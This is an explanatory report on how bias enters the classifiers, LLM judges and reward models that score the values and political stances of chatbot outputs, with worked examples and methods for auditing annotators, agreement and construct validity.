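# Bias in the classifiers that score the values and stances of AI outputs, and how to audit it

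## What value and stance classifiers are and where their scores are used

A value classifier is a language model that labels the human values a text expresses, such as security, tradition or care. A stance classifier is a language model that labels which side of an issue a text takes and how strongly. AI developers and academic researchers run these classifiers on chatbot responses, often hundreds of thousands of them, to learn which values a chatbot expresses or whether it leans to one political side.

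Two other kinds of model also score AI outputs. An LLM judge (also called a "grader" or "autograder") is a general large language model that scores another model's responses according to written instructions, called a rubric. A reward model learns from human preferences between responses, and developers use its score to train another model. In this report, "scorer" means any of the four where the difference does not matter. Every scorer is influenced by the people who set its standard and by the language model it is built on. An audit tries to identify these influences and measure how much they change the scores.

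### One response, four scores

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the country should lower its cap on migration, and the chatbot answers:

> A lower cap would give towns time to build the schools and clinics that everyone needs, and voters can fairly expect the rules at the border to hold. The lower cap would also keep some families apart for years.

The four scorers might return the following (the response and the scores are made up).

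| Scorer | Output for this response |
|---|---|
| Value classifier | Security (societal) 0.64; conformity to rules 0.41; caring 0.22; sixteen other values below 0.10 |
| Stance classifier | 2, "mostly pro" a lower cap |
| LLM judge | 0.4 on a scale of political bias from 0 to 1, mainly for covering one side more fully |
| Reward model | 1.7 |

The first row is modeled on the classifiers in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), which return a probability for each of 19 values in a taxonomy by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Those classifiers label one sentence at a time, but the table treats the whole response as a single unit. A value counts as present when its probability passes a cut-off, which the paper sets at 0.18. The response has three values at that cut-off, but raising it to 0.25 would remove care and leave two.

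The stance label follows the scale in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a test of how chatbots write about political issues. The scale runs from 1, "only pro", to 5, "only con", with a separate label for refusals. A 2 means that the text argues one side and briefly mentions the other, which fits the remark about families. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses coarser labels: support, oppose, neutral and uncertain. Under that scheme the response would probably count as "support", and the label would not record the hedge.

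The judge's rubric is modeled on the one in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which lists five forms of bias, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, amplifying the user's slant, and covering one perspective at the expense of others. The last counts as bias only if the user did not ask for a one-sided text, so the judge needs the question as well as the answer.

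The reward model's 1.7 means nothing by itself. It becomes informative only next to the score of another response to the same question.

These four names overlap because "value" and "stance" refer to what a scorer measures, while "judge" and "reward model" refer to how its developers built it. The stance classifier that Röttger and colleagues used is also an LLM judge, since it is a general model, Llama-3.1 70B, given a prompt of up to 380 words plus the name of the issue. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) describes a stance classifier in the older sense, a smaller model fine-tuned on 1,320 chatbot answers. An auditor has to check which kind of classifier a paper describes, because only the fine-tuned kind has training labels to inspect.

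### From human labels to a published number

The process starts with annotators, who label texts for training or checking a scorer. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used collection for which three crowdworkers judged each of 9,324 arguments against 54 values. In a smaller effort by Röttger and colleagues, two authors labelled 500 responses, and a third settled the 14 on which they differed.

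Bias can enter through the definition of a value, before anyone labels a text. If the guidelines illustrate "security" with examples about borders and crime but none about losing a job, careful annotators will reproduce that slant. The quality a scorer is supposed to measure is called its construct, and construct validity is the extent to which the scores track it. Bias can also enter through the choice of annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to three sources: the text (ambiguity, missing context), the task (unclear guidelines, the rating scale, fatigue) and the annotators themselves, including their moral values and political attitudes. Some of this disagreement is random, but some is systematic, meaning that the same people would differ in the same way if they labelled the texts again.

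Most training methods require one label per text, so annotators' answers have to be merged, usually by majority vote. This makes minority views rarer in the labels than they are among the annotators. Suppose 30% of the annotator pool would read a certain kind of response as hostile to tradition, and 70% would not. With three randomly chosen annotators per text, the 30% view wins the vote on about 22% of these responses. With nine, it wins on about 10%. Adding annotators therefore makes the labels more consistent but the minority reading rarer in the data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, describes majority voting as a site of discrimination because it treats disagreement as noise even in tasks where no single right answer exists.

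Other merging rules may have the same problem. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Xu and Jurgens group such methods together because they all assume that each text has one hidden true label and treat departures from it as annotator error. Under that assumption, a group of annotators that consistently reads texts in its own way can look careless. The alternative is to keep every annotator's label and train a model to predict the spread of answers, or each annotator's answer separately.

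The third step is to build the scorer. To train a classifier, developers adjust a pretrained language model, the base model, until its outputs match the merged labels. The classifier may learn shortcuts during training. If nearly every training sentence about borders carries the label "security", the word "border" alone may trigger the label. The base model also brings associations from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines this source of bias in reward models.

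An LLM judge has no labelled training set of its own, so its standard comes from the rubric and from its developer's general training, most of which outsiders cannot examine. The rubric's wording therefore helps set the standard, as labels do for a trained classifier. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), for instance, uses a judge to rate how far a response supports a given Schwartz value, on five levels from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". The prompt instructs the judge to look beyond phrases that merely name the value to the intent, actions and attitudes in the response, though a different author could reasonably have written the opposite instruction.

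Human labels can still be used to check the finished judge, and are then called reference labels. Röttger and colleagues tested 13 language models with 8 prompt set-ups on their 500 labelled responses and kept the best performer, so a few authors' labels determined which judge scored everything else. OpenAI checked its grader against reference responses written to illustrate the company's own standard of objectivity. Agreement with those responses shows that the grader applies OpenAI's standard, but not whether readers with different politics would accept that standard.

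Researchers then apply the scorer to texts that no annotator has seen. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign stance labels to 146,350 outputs about issues in the 2026 Swedish election. It used the labels from *IssueBench* but a different scoring model and political setting, so the original check on Llama does not establish that the new scores are accurate. Similarly, a classifier trained on Yeste and Rosso's sentences, which come from news articles and party manifestos, would have to score a different style of writing in chatbot answers. If the scorer runs on a company's servers, the company may also replace the underlying model partway through a project.

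Sometimes a classifier first selects which texts will be scored. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and used a prompted model to keep only the subjective ones, which left 308,210. A second prompt then had a Claude model name the values that Claude had shown in each conversation, using short free-form labels such as "personal agency". If the filter drops one sort of political conversation more often than another, the results will under-represent that sort even if the later labelling is perfect.

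The scores end up as either a published result or a training signal. Huang and colleagues report how often each value appears. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares chatbots from several companies on 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposing political sides, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Summarising the scores involves further choices. Anthropic gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how much the topic matters to voters. Röttger and colleagues say a model has a clear tendency on an issue when at least half of its responses take the same stance. Fewer issues would qualify if the threshold were 60%.

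The same Anthropic post describes the other use of scores, which is in training. In what the company calls character training, reinforcement learning rewards the model for responses closer to written traits, one of which is to discuss politics as objectively as possible. Biased scores can change the trained model when they are used this way, in addition to misinforming readers when they are published.

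### How a reward model learns from pairs

Annotators find it easier to choose between two responses than to give one an absolute grade, so each training example for a reward model usually consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating these choices as ground truth, since people make them under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the preferences can come from human annotators, a prompted language model or both. When a language model is used as a judge, its biases enter the reward model's training data.

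To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. The reward model gives each response a number, r. The formula converts the gap between two numbers into the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

e is the constant 2.718…, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the migration answer above scores 1.7 and a rival answer, which argues against the cap, scores 0.9, the gap of 0.8 gives a 69% probability that an annotator prefers the first. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this probability, so a single reward has no meaning on its own.

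Training works backwards from the annotators' choices. For each pair, the procedure computes the probability that the current scores give to the response the annotator actually chose, and then a penalty, the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.17 if the annotator chose the rival. In the second case, training adjusts the model more strongly, to narrow or reverse the gap between the two scores. After many thousands of pairs, the scores tend to rank responses as the annotators did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives code for the standard reward model, a language model with one added layer that converts its internal representation of the whole response into a single number. Developers use this number to pick the best of several candidate responses, or as the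 reward in further training.

According to the same textbook, even when annotators rate how much better one response is than another, the usual practice is to keep only which one they preferred, so most information about the strength of their preferences is lost.

The score also hides disagreement between people. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the answer for the cap and 40 prefer the answer against it. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41 in favour of the first answer. A pool of annotators with the proportions reversed would produce a gap of 0.41 in favour of the second, without anyone having changed their mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons produce a score that depends on which people are sampled and how their preferences are combined, not a neutral human preference.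 Majority voting has the same problem, but it is harder to see here because the finished model gives a single number and no vote count.

### Measuring agreement

To check a scorer, an auditor compares its labels with reference labels on the same texts. For example, a human annotator and a scorer each go through the same 100 responses and flag those that are politically one-sided. Each flags 10 responses, but they have only 5 in common.

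| | Annotator flags | Annotator does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Scorer does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of texts that the scorer and the annotator label the same way, here 5 plus 85 out of 100, or 90%. If the annotator's labels are taken as correct, sensitivity is the share of one-sided responses that the scorer catches, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that the scorer flags, here 5 out of 90, or about 6%.

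When a label applies to only 10% of outputs, a scorer with 90% agreement can miss half of the cases it is meant to find. A scorer that never flagged anything would also reach 90%, because percent agreement on a rare label mostly reflects how rare the label is.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. With observed agreement P_o and chance agreement P_e,

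$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. If both raters flagged 10% of responses at random, they would both flag a given response 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is less than half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the scorer that never flags gets.

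The answer depends on what "chance" means. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, and in the simplest each rater tosses a fair coin. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same 100 responses give a kappa of 0.80. Readers therefore need to know which statistic a report used to calculate a chance-corrected figure.

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful for messier data because it can handle more than two raters and texts that some raters skipped. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a disagreement between "only pro" and "mostly pro" as smaller than one between "only pro" and "only con".

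No fixed value of kappa or alpha makes a scorer good enough. People disagree with each other on contested questions, and their level of agreement, called the noise ceiling, limits how closely a scorer can be expected to agree with them.

### Random error and differential error

A low alpha also does not show why raters disagree, as *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the UK AI Security Institute, illustrates with simulated data. A judge that grades every response two points below the human annotator on a ten-point scale may have the same alpha as a judge whose grades scatter at random. The first judge ranks the responses exactly as the annotator does and can be corrected by adding two points to each grade, whereas the second judge's errors vary unpredictably between responses, so no such adjustment can remove them.

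The most important question in a bias audit is whether the scorer's errors fall evenly on the things being compared. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, each give one-sided answers 20% of the time, and a scorer has a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 10% for both. In every hundred answers from each chatbot, it will flag 15 of the 20 one-sided answers and 8 of the 80 others, so both chatbots show a rate of 23%. This overstates the true rate but correctly shows that the chatbots are equal. In a small sample, chance may push the two measured rates a few points apart, but over thousands of responses this random error mostly averages out. Even then, the scorer's errors shrink real differences. If B's true rate were 40%, the scorer would show 36% for B and 23% for A, a gap of 13 points instead of the true 20.

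Now suppose the false positive rate is 10% for A and 20% for B, perhaps because B writes in a blunter style that the scorer misclassifies as partisan. With both true rates back at 20%, A's measured rate is still 23%, but B's is 31%. This is differential error, an error rate that differs between the groups, topics or models being compared. Scoring more responses doesn't remove the false 8-point gap. It only narrows the margin of error around it, which makes the gap look more reliable.

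Kappa also cannot detect whether a scorer makes more errors on one chatbot than on another. In the table of 100 responses, the scorer wrongly flagged 5 of the 90 that the annotator passed. Suppose 45 of those 90 came from chatbot A and 45 from chatbot B. The five false flags might be spread across both, or all five might be on B's responses, giving B a false positive rate of 11% and A a rate of zero. Kappa is 0.44 in both cases, so an auditor has to compute the error rates for each chatbot separately.

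## Checking what a value label means

Every error rate in the comparison of chatbots A and B is calculated by treating the annotator's label as correct. A scorer can match these labels almost perfectly and still mislead if they record something other than what the published result claims. Suppose annotators mark "tradition" whenever a text mentions customs or heritage, and a newspaper then reports that a chatbot holds traditional values. The newspaper is wrong even if the classifier applied the label exactly as the annotators did. An audit therefore starts by checking what the label means.

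Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. No instrument measures conscientiousness directly, the way a tape measure measures height, so a test score is only evidence about it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this distinction between a construct, such as conscientiousness, and its score to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They treated construct validity as one kind of validity among several. According to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Samuel Messick later made it the overarching idea, with the other kinds as sources of evidence for it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, points out that construct validity comes in degrees and depends on context.

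### Writing the construct down and testing it

The auditor first defines the value in a sentence or two, even if the scorer's developers never did. A definition of security might read: "The response, in its own voice, treats the safety or stability of people or society as a reason for or against something." The phrase "in its own voice" excludes views that the response only reports, and "a reason for or against" excludes a response that only mentions a border. The definition should also specify the unit being scored (a sentence, a response or a conversation) and whether text that the user requested counts.

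An annotation guide then explains how to apply the definition to borderline cases, such as a response that recommends a bicycle helmet without giving a reason. Two or more people separately label the same sample of real outputs without seeing the scorer's labels. If they keep disagreeing about the same kind of text, the guide needs another rule. After that, the auditor can test the scorer's labels in three ways.

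Content validity means that a measure covers all the important parts of its construct. Schwartz's value of security includes a person's own health and safety as well as public order. The auditor lists these parts, looks for examples of each in the guide and the training data, and computes the scorer's sensitivity for each. A scorer that catches 80% of the passages about crime but 30% of those about illness measures only part of security, and some political parties talk about that part more than others. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, finds that researchers rarely check the content of test items they write themselves or generate with a model.

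Convergent validity means the scores agree with other measures of the same construct, such as human labels or a second scorer. If both scorers use the same base model, they may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are valid.

The scores should also stay low when a text expresses only a neighbouring quality, a property called discriminant validity. Schwartz arranged his values in a circle, and *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) explains that neighbouring values are compatible while those on opposite sides tend to conflict. Security is close to conformity, and a text about obeying safety rules expresses both, so the auditor needs texts that express only one of the two. For example, "Take a torch and a warm coat on the hike" involves safety but no rule. The auditor should test length, politeness and hedging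 in the same way, since a scorer may respond to any of them.

Few researchers do all this. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used a language model as a measuring instrument. They tested convergent validity in 38 tasks but rarely tested other kinds. Of the 42 tasks with any reported check, 28 had only one kind.

### ValueEval

In the public ValueEval competitions of 2023 and 2024, research teams built classifiers for Schwartz's values, and the organisers scored the classifiers on held-back texts. The usual score is F1, which combines recall (another name for sensitivity) with precision, the share of a classifier's labels that match the reference labels.

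$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the earlier table of 100 responses, precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.50. A scorer that flagged every response would have 100% recall but 10% precision, for an F1 of 0.18. ValueEval averages F1 over all values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) introduced the label set, and its first classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.25. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used the same 54 values, grouped into 20 categories, for the 2023 competition. They restricted annotation to 27 crowdworkers who had passed an earlier selection, and 13 of them returned. Annotators gave 774,360 yes/no answers for the 4,780 new arguments alone. The winning classifier reached an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for a baseline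 built on BERT, an older and smaller language model.

The 2024 competition used different texts and more expert annotators. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, which more than 70 value scholars labelled with 19 values. For each value, the scholars also recorded whether the text presents it as fulfilled ("attained") or thwarted ("constrained"). *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024* (Yunis, 2024) gives two examples about the Troubles in Northern Ireland. A sentence about relatives who campaign for justice counts as concern for others, attained, while one in which relatives regret that justice never came counts as the same value, constrained.

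Even these scholars often disagreed on the labels. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.546 overall and ranged from 0.367 for German to 0.696 for Greek, with English at 0.409. Team leaders then discussed the disputed sentences with their annotators and agreed on a single set of labels. The best classifier reached an average F1 of 0.39 on those labels. It scored 0.63 for protecting nature, 0.49 for societal security, 0.15 for independence of thought and zero for humility, which appears in 0.2% of sentences. A claim about how often a chatbot expresses independence of thought would be poorly supported if it relied on this classifier, regardless of the average F1.

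The organisers also ran the 2023 winner on the 2024 texts without retraining it. Its F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.20, below the 0.24 of a BERT baseline trained on the new data. Part of the fall comes from harder data, since many values are rarer in the 2024 texts and even the retrained baseline fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Harder data therefore explains very roughly 18 of the 36 points the winner lost. The other half probably arose because what the winner had learned from one kind of text did not carry over to another. The test does not separate the effect of genre from that of culture or language, because the winner was run on English translations of texts from nine languages. Kiesel and colleagues concluded that value detectors are not yet robust across genres.

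### Values in the Wild

In Anthropic's study of Claude's conversations, Huang and colleagues started without a fixed list of values. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for user values that the AI endorsed or helped to achieve, considerations the AI added, and values implied by how the AI reframed a request.

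Sonnet's free-form answers contained 3,307 different labels. A clustering program grouped labels with similar meanings, a language model named the groups, and the researchers edited the names by hand. This produced a hierarchy of 266 small clusters, 26 larger ones and five top-level categories: practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic (22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%).

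An open vocabulary can capture values that Schwartz's list doesn't include, such as "historical accuracy", but its labels have no definitions to test them against. "Clarity", "clear communication" and "directness" are separate entries in the top ten values that users expressed. Merging them would change the ranking, so the cluster percentages are safer to quote than the counts for single labels, although those percentages depend on how the labels are clustered.

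Six reviewers checked the labels for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They saw the extracted values and the model's reasoning, thought about which values they would have named, and judged whether the output covered these without reading too much or too little into the text. They accepted the AI values in 98.8% of cases (79 of 80), the users' values in 93.8%, and the labels of how far Claude supported the users' values in 90.0%.

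This check would catch invented or absurd labels. It would not show whether reviewers who had not seen the labels would have named the same values, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between reviewers. People tend to accept a plausible label when they are shown one. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), annotators first corrected a model's visible emotion labels, and agreement was 70% to 80%. The study then tried a blind round but went back to showing the labels. An auditor could repeat the Claude check with decoy values extracted from other conversations. If reviewers accept "professionalism" on almost any conversation, the 98.8% figure is weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

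The model that extracted the values came from the same family as the chatbot under study. Huang and colleagues note that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour, and "helpfulness" was the most common value, appearing in 23.4% of conversations. They add that Claude may understand Claude's principles better than another model would. Running another company's model on a sample of the conversations would show how much the counts depend on the choice of model, but not which model is right.

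### How researchers checked newer classifiers

*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human debates in Chinese with AI-generated debates on the same topics. Its scorer, a prompted language model that is also given human-labelled examples where available, reached an F1 of 0.82 against human labels. GPT-4o with a direct prompt reached 0.64 and BERT 0.25. The scorer's recall was 0.91 and its precision was 0.74, so annotators had not marked about a quarter of the values it assigned.

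The main finding is that AI debates invoke more of Schwartz's ten basic values than human debates do (5.4 to 5.6 on average, against 4.9) and spread them more widely within each turn. If the scorer over-assigns values more often on AI prose, scoring error accounts for some of this difference. Li and colleagues report a single precision figure, but an auditor would want separate figures for human and AI turns. They also asked 120 judges from university debate teams, who did not know the source of each debate, which of two debates kept to a more focused core of values. The judges chose the human debate in 74% of the comparisons that included one. Because two quite different methods agree, the finding on focus is more believable than it would be from the F1 alone. Li and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as evidence of what a model believes.

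*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses decoys to check a classifier that labels model outputs with 16 possible values. Annotators saw the target value among three distractors and could choose any number of the four, including none. Precision was about 77% overall but below 60% for empathy and curiosity. The paper suggests that annotators see empathy as a default in chatbot answers and mark it only when a response shows more than usual. The classifier had no such rule. Annotators also confused curiosity with engagement, so the label set itself does not separate the two clearly. In 46% of examples, they disagreed on whether any value was present.

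*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tested discrimination between values by changing the outputs. It steered a model towards chosen values, and 51 people rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly each response expressed these and other values. Ratings rose for the targeted values, as they should have, and hardly changed for the rest, but the rise was only 0.19 points. The design is partly circular, because the value classifier was also used to determine which values were irrelevant to each scenario.

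Several papers report that a scorer agrees with people better than people agree with each other. In one study, where people graded responses out of five, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.21 between the scorer and humans and 0.10 between humans. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) checked a value classifier on 4,562 posts, each with at least four human ratings. The classifier's average distance from the consensus was 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single annotator.

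Such results are weaker evidence than they seem, because averaging removes individual quirks. If four people rate a post 1, 2, 4 and 5, the consensus is 3, and a scorer that gives it a 3 is closer to the consensus than any of them. A scorer that rated every post near the middle of the scale could do well in the same way. The auditor should therefore also check whether the scorer scores the posts that people rate high above the posts they rate low.

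### Recurring faults

The most common confusion is between mentioning a value and endorsing it. People make this mistake too. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues rechecked 727 arguments by hand, concentrating on religious texts and newspaper editorials, partly because the conclusions in those sources often refer to values themselves, which had confused some crowdworkers. The 2024 labels, "attained" and "constrained," do not solve the problem. The relatives who regret that justice never came want justice, yet their sentence counts as constrained, so anyone who reads "constrained" as "rejects" would reverse their view.

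Labeling values in chatbot output involves a complication that newspaper articles don't, because users request the text. If someone asks for a prayer, the prayer will express religious devotion, and Huang and colleagues found it arguable whether that value belongs to the AI. Devotion fits their definition of a value because it guides what the prayer contains. They add that the model's willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance of the value, but that carrying out a request differs from endorsing a view. The same problem inflated their labels for support, because when users asked for persuasive posts, the extractor often recorded strong support for the users' values although Claude had only written what they requested.

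With a second prompt in the study, the scorer counts only values that the AI states explicitly and excludes text that is no more value-laden than the user's instructions required. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to shorten product titles for a shop. The main prompt produced the labels helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, while the stricter prompt produced none. Both results are defensible under their own definitions, so a report that quotes either must include the definition. For political essays, the scorer also needs to see the user's request, and what counts as neutral depends on further choices about the standard of neutrality.

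Some classifiers allow only one value per text. Yunis built one for ValueEval and came second, partly because only 6% of the labelled sentences had more than one value. Chatbot answers contain many more values, and the two models in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* expressed 5.3 and 4.7 of the 16 values per response. A single label for the migration answer discussed earlier would record security and miss the sentence about separated families. If a chatbot habitually mentions care second, a one-label classifier will give it a very low score for care.

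Forcing annotators to choose one value also makes them look more divided than they are. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators chose the main value of 1,000 short Russian texts from a list of ten, with two annotators independently labeling each text. The two chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, but at least one chose the reference value for 95%, which suggests that many disagreements were about which value to rank first.

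The 2023 ValueEval winner's drop in performance shows the risk of applying a classifier trained on human arguments to AI prose. Manifestos and short debate arguments mostly argue for one side. Chatbot answers hedge, list considerations for both sides and add courtesies, and by Li and colleagues' measure they spread their values more thinly within a turn. An F1 score on human arguments doesn't measure how well a classifier handles these differences, so the auditor has to label a sample of at least a few hundred actual outputs, including some from every chatbot being compared.

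### Minimal pairs

A quicker test for the first two faults uses texts that differ only in what should change the label. The made-up examples below concern tradition. The middle column gives the expected output for a classifier that labels references to values, as ValueEval classifiers do. The right-hand column gives the expected output for a classifier meant to label what the response itself endorses.

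| Text | Reference to a value | Endorsement of a value |
|---|---|---|
| Report: "Many villagers say the festival should keep its old form." | Tradition, attained | None |
| Endorsement: "The festival should keep its old form." | Tradition, attained | Endorses tradition |
| Rejection: "The festival should not keep its old form." | Tradition, constrained | Rejects tradition |
| Regret: "Sadly, the festival has lost its old form." | Tradition, constrained | Endorses tradition |
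| Request: the endorsement again, after a user asks for a speech defending the festival | Tradition, attained | None (requested text) |
| No keyword: "Our grandparents danced these steps, and our children should too." | Tradition, attained | Endorses tradition |
| Keyword only: "The Old Tradition Café opens at nine." | None | None |

A classifier that reacts only to the topic will give the first three sentences the same label. If that label is "endorses tradition", the classifier will get one of the three right, so it would score 33% over many such sets without distinguishing between the sentences. The auditor should therefore count a set as passed only when the classifier labels every sentence in it correctly. If the classifier returns probabilities, it should score the endorsement clearly higher than the report, even when both are above the cut-off.

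The auditor then writes similar sets for the other values, and varies the political content within each value. "Families should be safe from burglary" and "Families should be safe from eviction" both endorse security under Schwartz's definition. A classifier that recognises only the first measures a narrower construct than its label implies. Before using the sets, the auditor should give them to two people who have not seen the expected outputs and ask them to label each sentence. If their labels differ from the table, the definition is probably at fault. A classifier may pass every set and still fail on long answers that combine quotation, concession and recommendation in one paragraph, so the sets cannot replace the labelled sample.

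### Whether a value label can be correct

A sceptic might reply that values have no correct labels, so the expected outputs are only opinions and an audit just replaces the developer's opinion with the auditor's. There is good evidence for this view. *Whose Values?* (2025) asked people which values social media posts express and compared how they ranked those values. The average correlation between two people was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o without special training had a correlation of 0.17 with people, which is hard to call a failure when people agree with each other only slightly more.

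A value label can be right or wrong relative to a stated construct, even if nobody can prove that the construct is the right one. Economists disagree about what a price index should include, but an index that is supposed to include rents is wrong if it leaves them out. Similarly, if the labelling guide excludes reported views, a classifier that marks "Many villagers say" as endorsement has made a mistake, whatever one believes about tradition. The labels also aren't arbitrary in practice. The scholars who labelled the Greek texts for ValueEval reached an alpha of about 0.7 before they discussed their differences, and that much agreement would have been unlikely without a shared understanding of the categories.

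The German team worked with the same 19 values and reached an agreement of 0.37, so stating what is being measured does not guarantee that annotators will agree. A guide can settle whether quotations count, but it cannot list every case in which one reader sees concern for public safety and another sees a wish to control people. Two groups of careful annotators may follow the same guide and still differ consistently on such texts, and a classifier will reproduce the reading of whichever group its developers hired.

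## Checking who labelled the training data

Majority voting can turn a small difference between groups of annotators into a large difference in the labels. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 55% of older annotators and 45% of younger ones would read a certain kind of chatbot answer as hostile to tradition. If nine annotators rate each answer and the majority decides the label, an all-older pool would label 62% of such answers hostile and an all-younger pool 38%, so a 10-point gap between the groups becomes a 24-point gap in the labels.

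Training can widen the gap. If the classifier cannot tell these answers apart, its most accurate prediction for each one is the more common label. It would then flag all of them after training on the older pool and none after training on the younger pool. Checking the annotators for careless work would not reveal the problem.

### Documents to ask for

An auditor needs six things from whoever built the classifier.

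| Ask for | What it should record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Platform, country, pay, any qualifying test, and who was removed and why | The test has "correct" answers to contested questions |
| Annotators | How many there were, how many texts each labelled, and their self-reported age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics and relevant beliefs | A handful of people supplied most of the labels |
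| Guidelines | The exact wording, the examples, and what annotators could see beside each text | The examples for a value all come from one political side |
| Labels per text | The usual number and the lowest | Contested texts have only one or two labels |
| Unmerged labels | Every label, with a code in place of the annotator's name | Only the final label survives |
| Merging rule | The formula, any weights, and how ties and disputes were settled | The rule gives less weight to people who often dissent |

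Many developers will not have all of this. Most datasets for language tasks come with no information about their annotators, as Hu and Collier (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*. Standards for such records exist, however. Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped develop the widely used toxicity detector Perspective API, lists among its research a framework for recording how a dataset's developers defined the task, selected annotators, chose a platform and maintained the data. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a file format with a field for annotator demographics. Developers may reasonably give age bands and broad regions instead of exact details, because a rare combination of attributes can identify a person.

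If only merged labels are available, the auditor can ask a new, documented pool of annotators to relabel a few hundred of the training texts. This measures how far the original labels depart from the new pool's, though it doesn't reveal who the original annotators were. The auditor can make the same requests about the reference labels used for an LLM judge and the people whose choices train a reward model.

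### Dialect and beliefs

Most of the evidence on annotators comes from toxicity classifiers, which label rude or hateful text. Developers collect labels for toxicity and value classifiers in much the same way, but the effects of annotators may differ in size.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely the tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

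The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. This gap was not visible in the classifier's accuracy, which was higher on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Annotators had marked the great majority of the African American English tweets as offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually be right.

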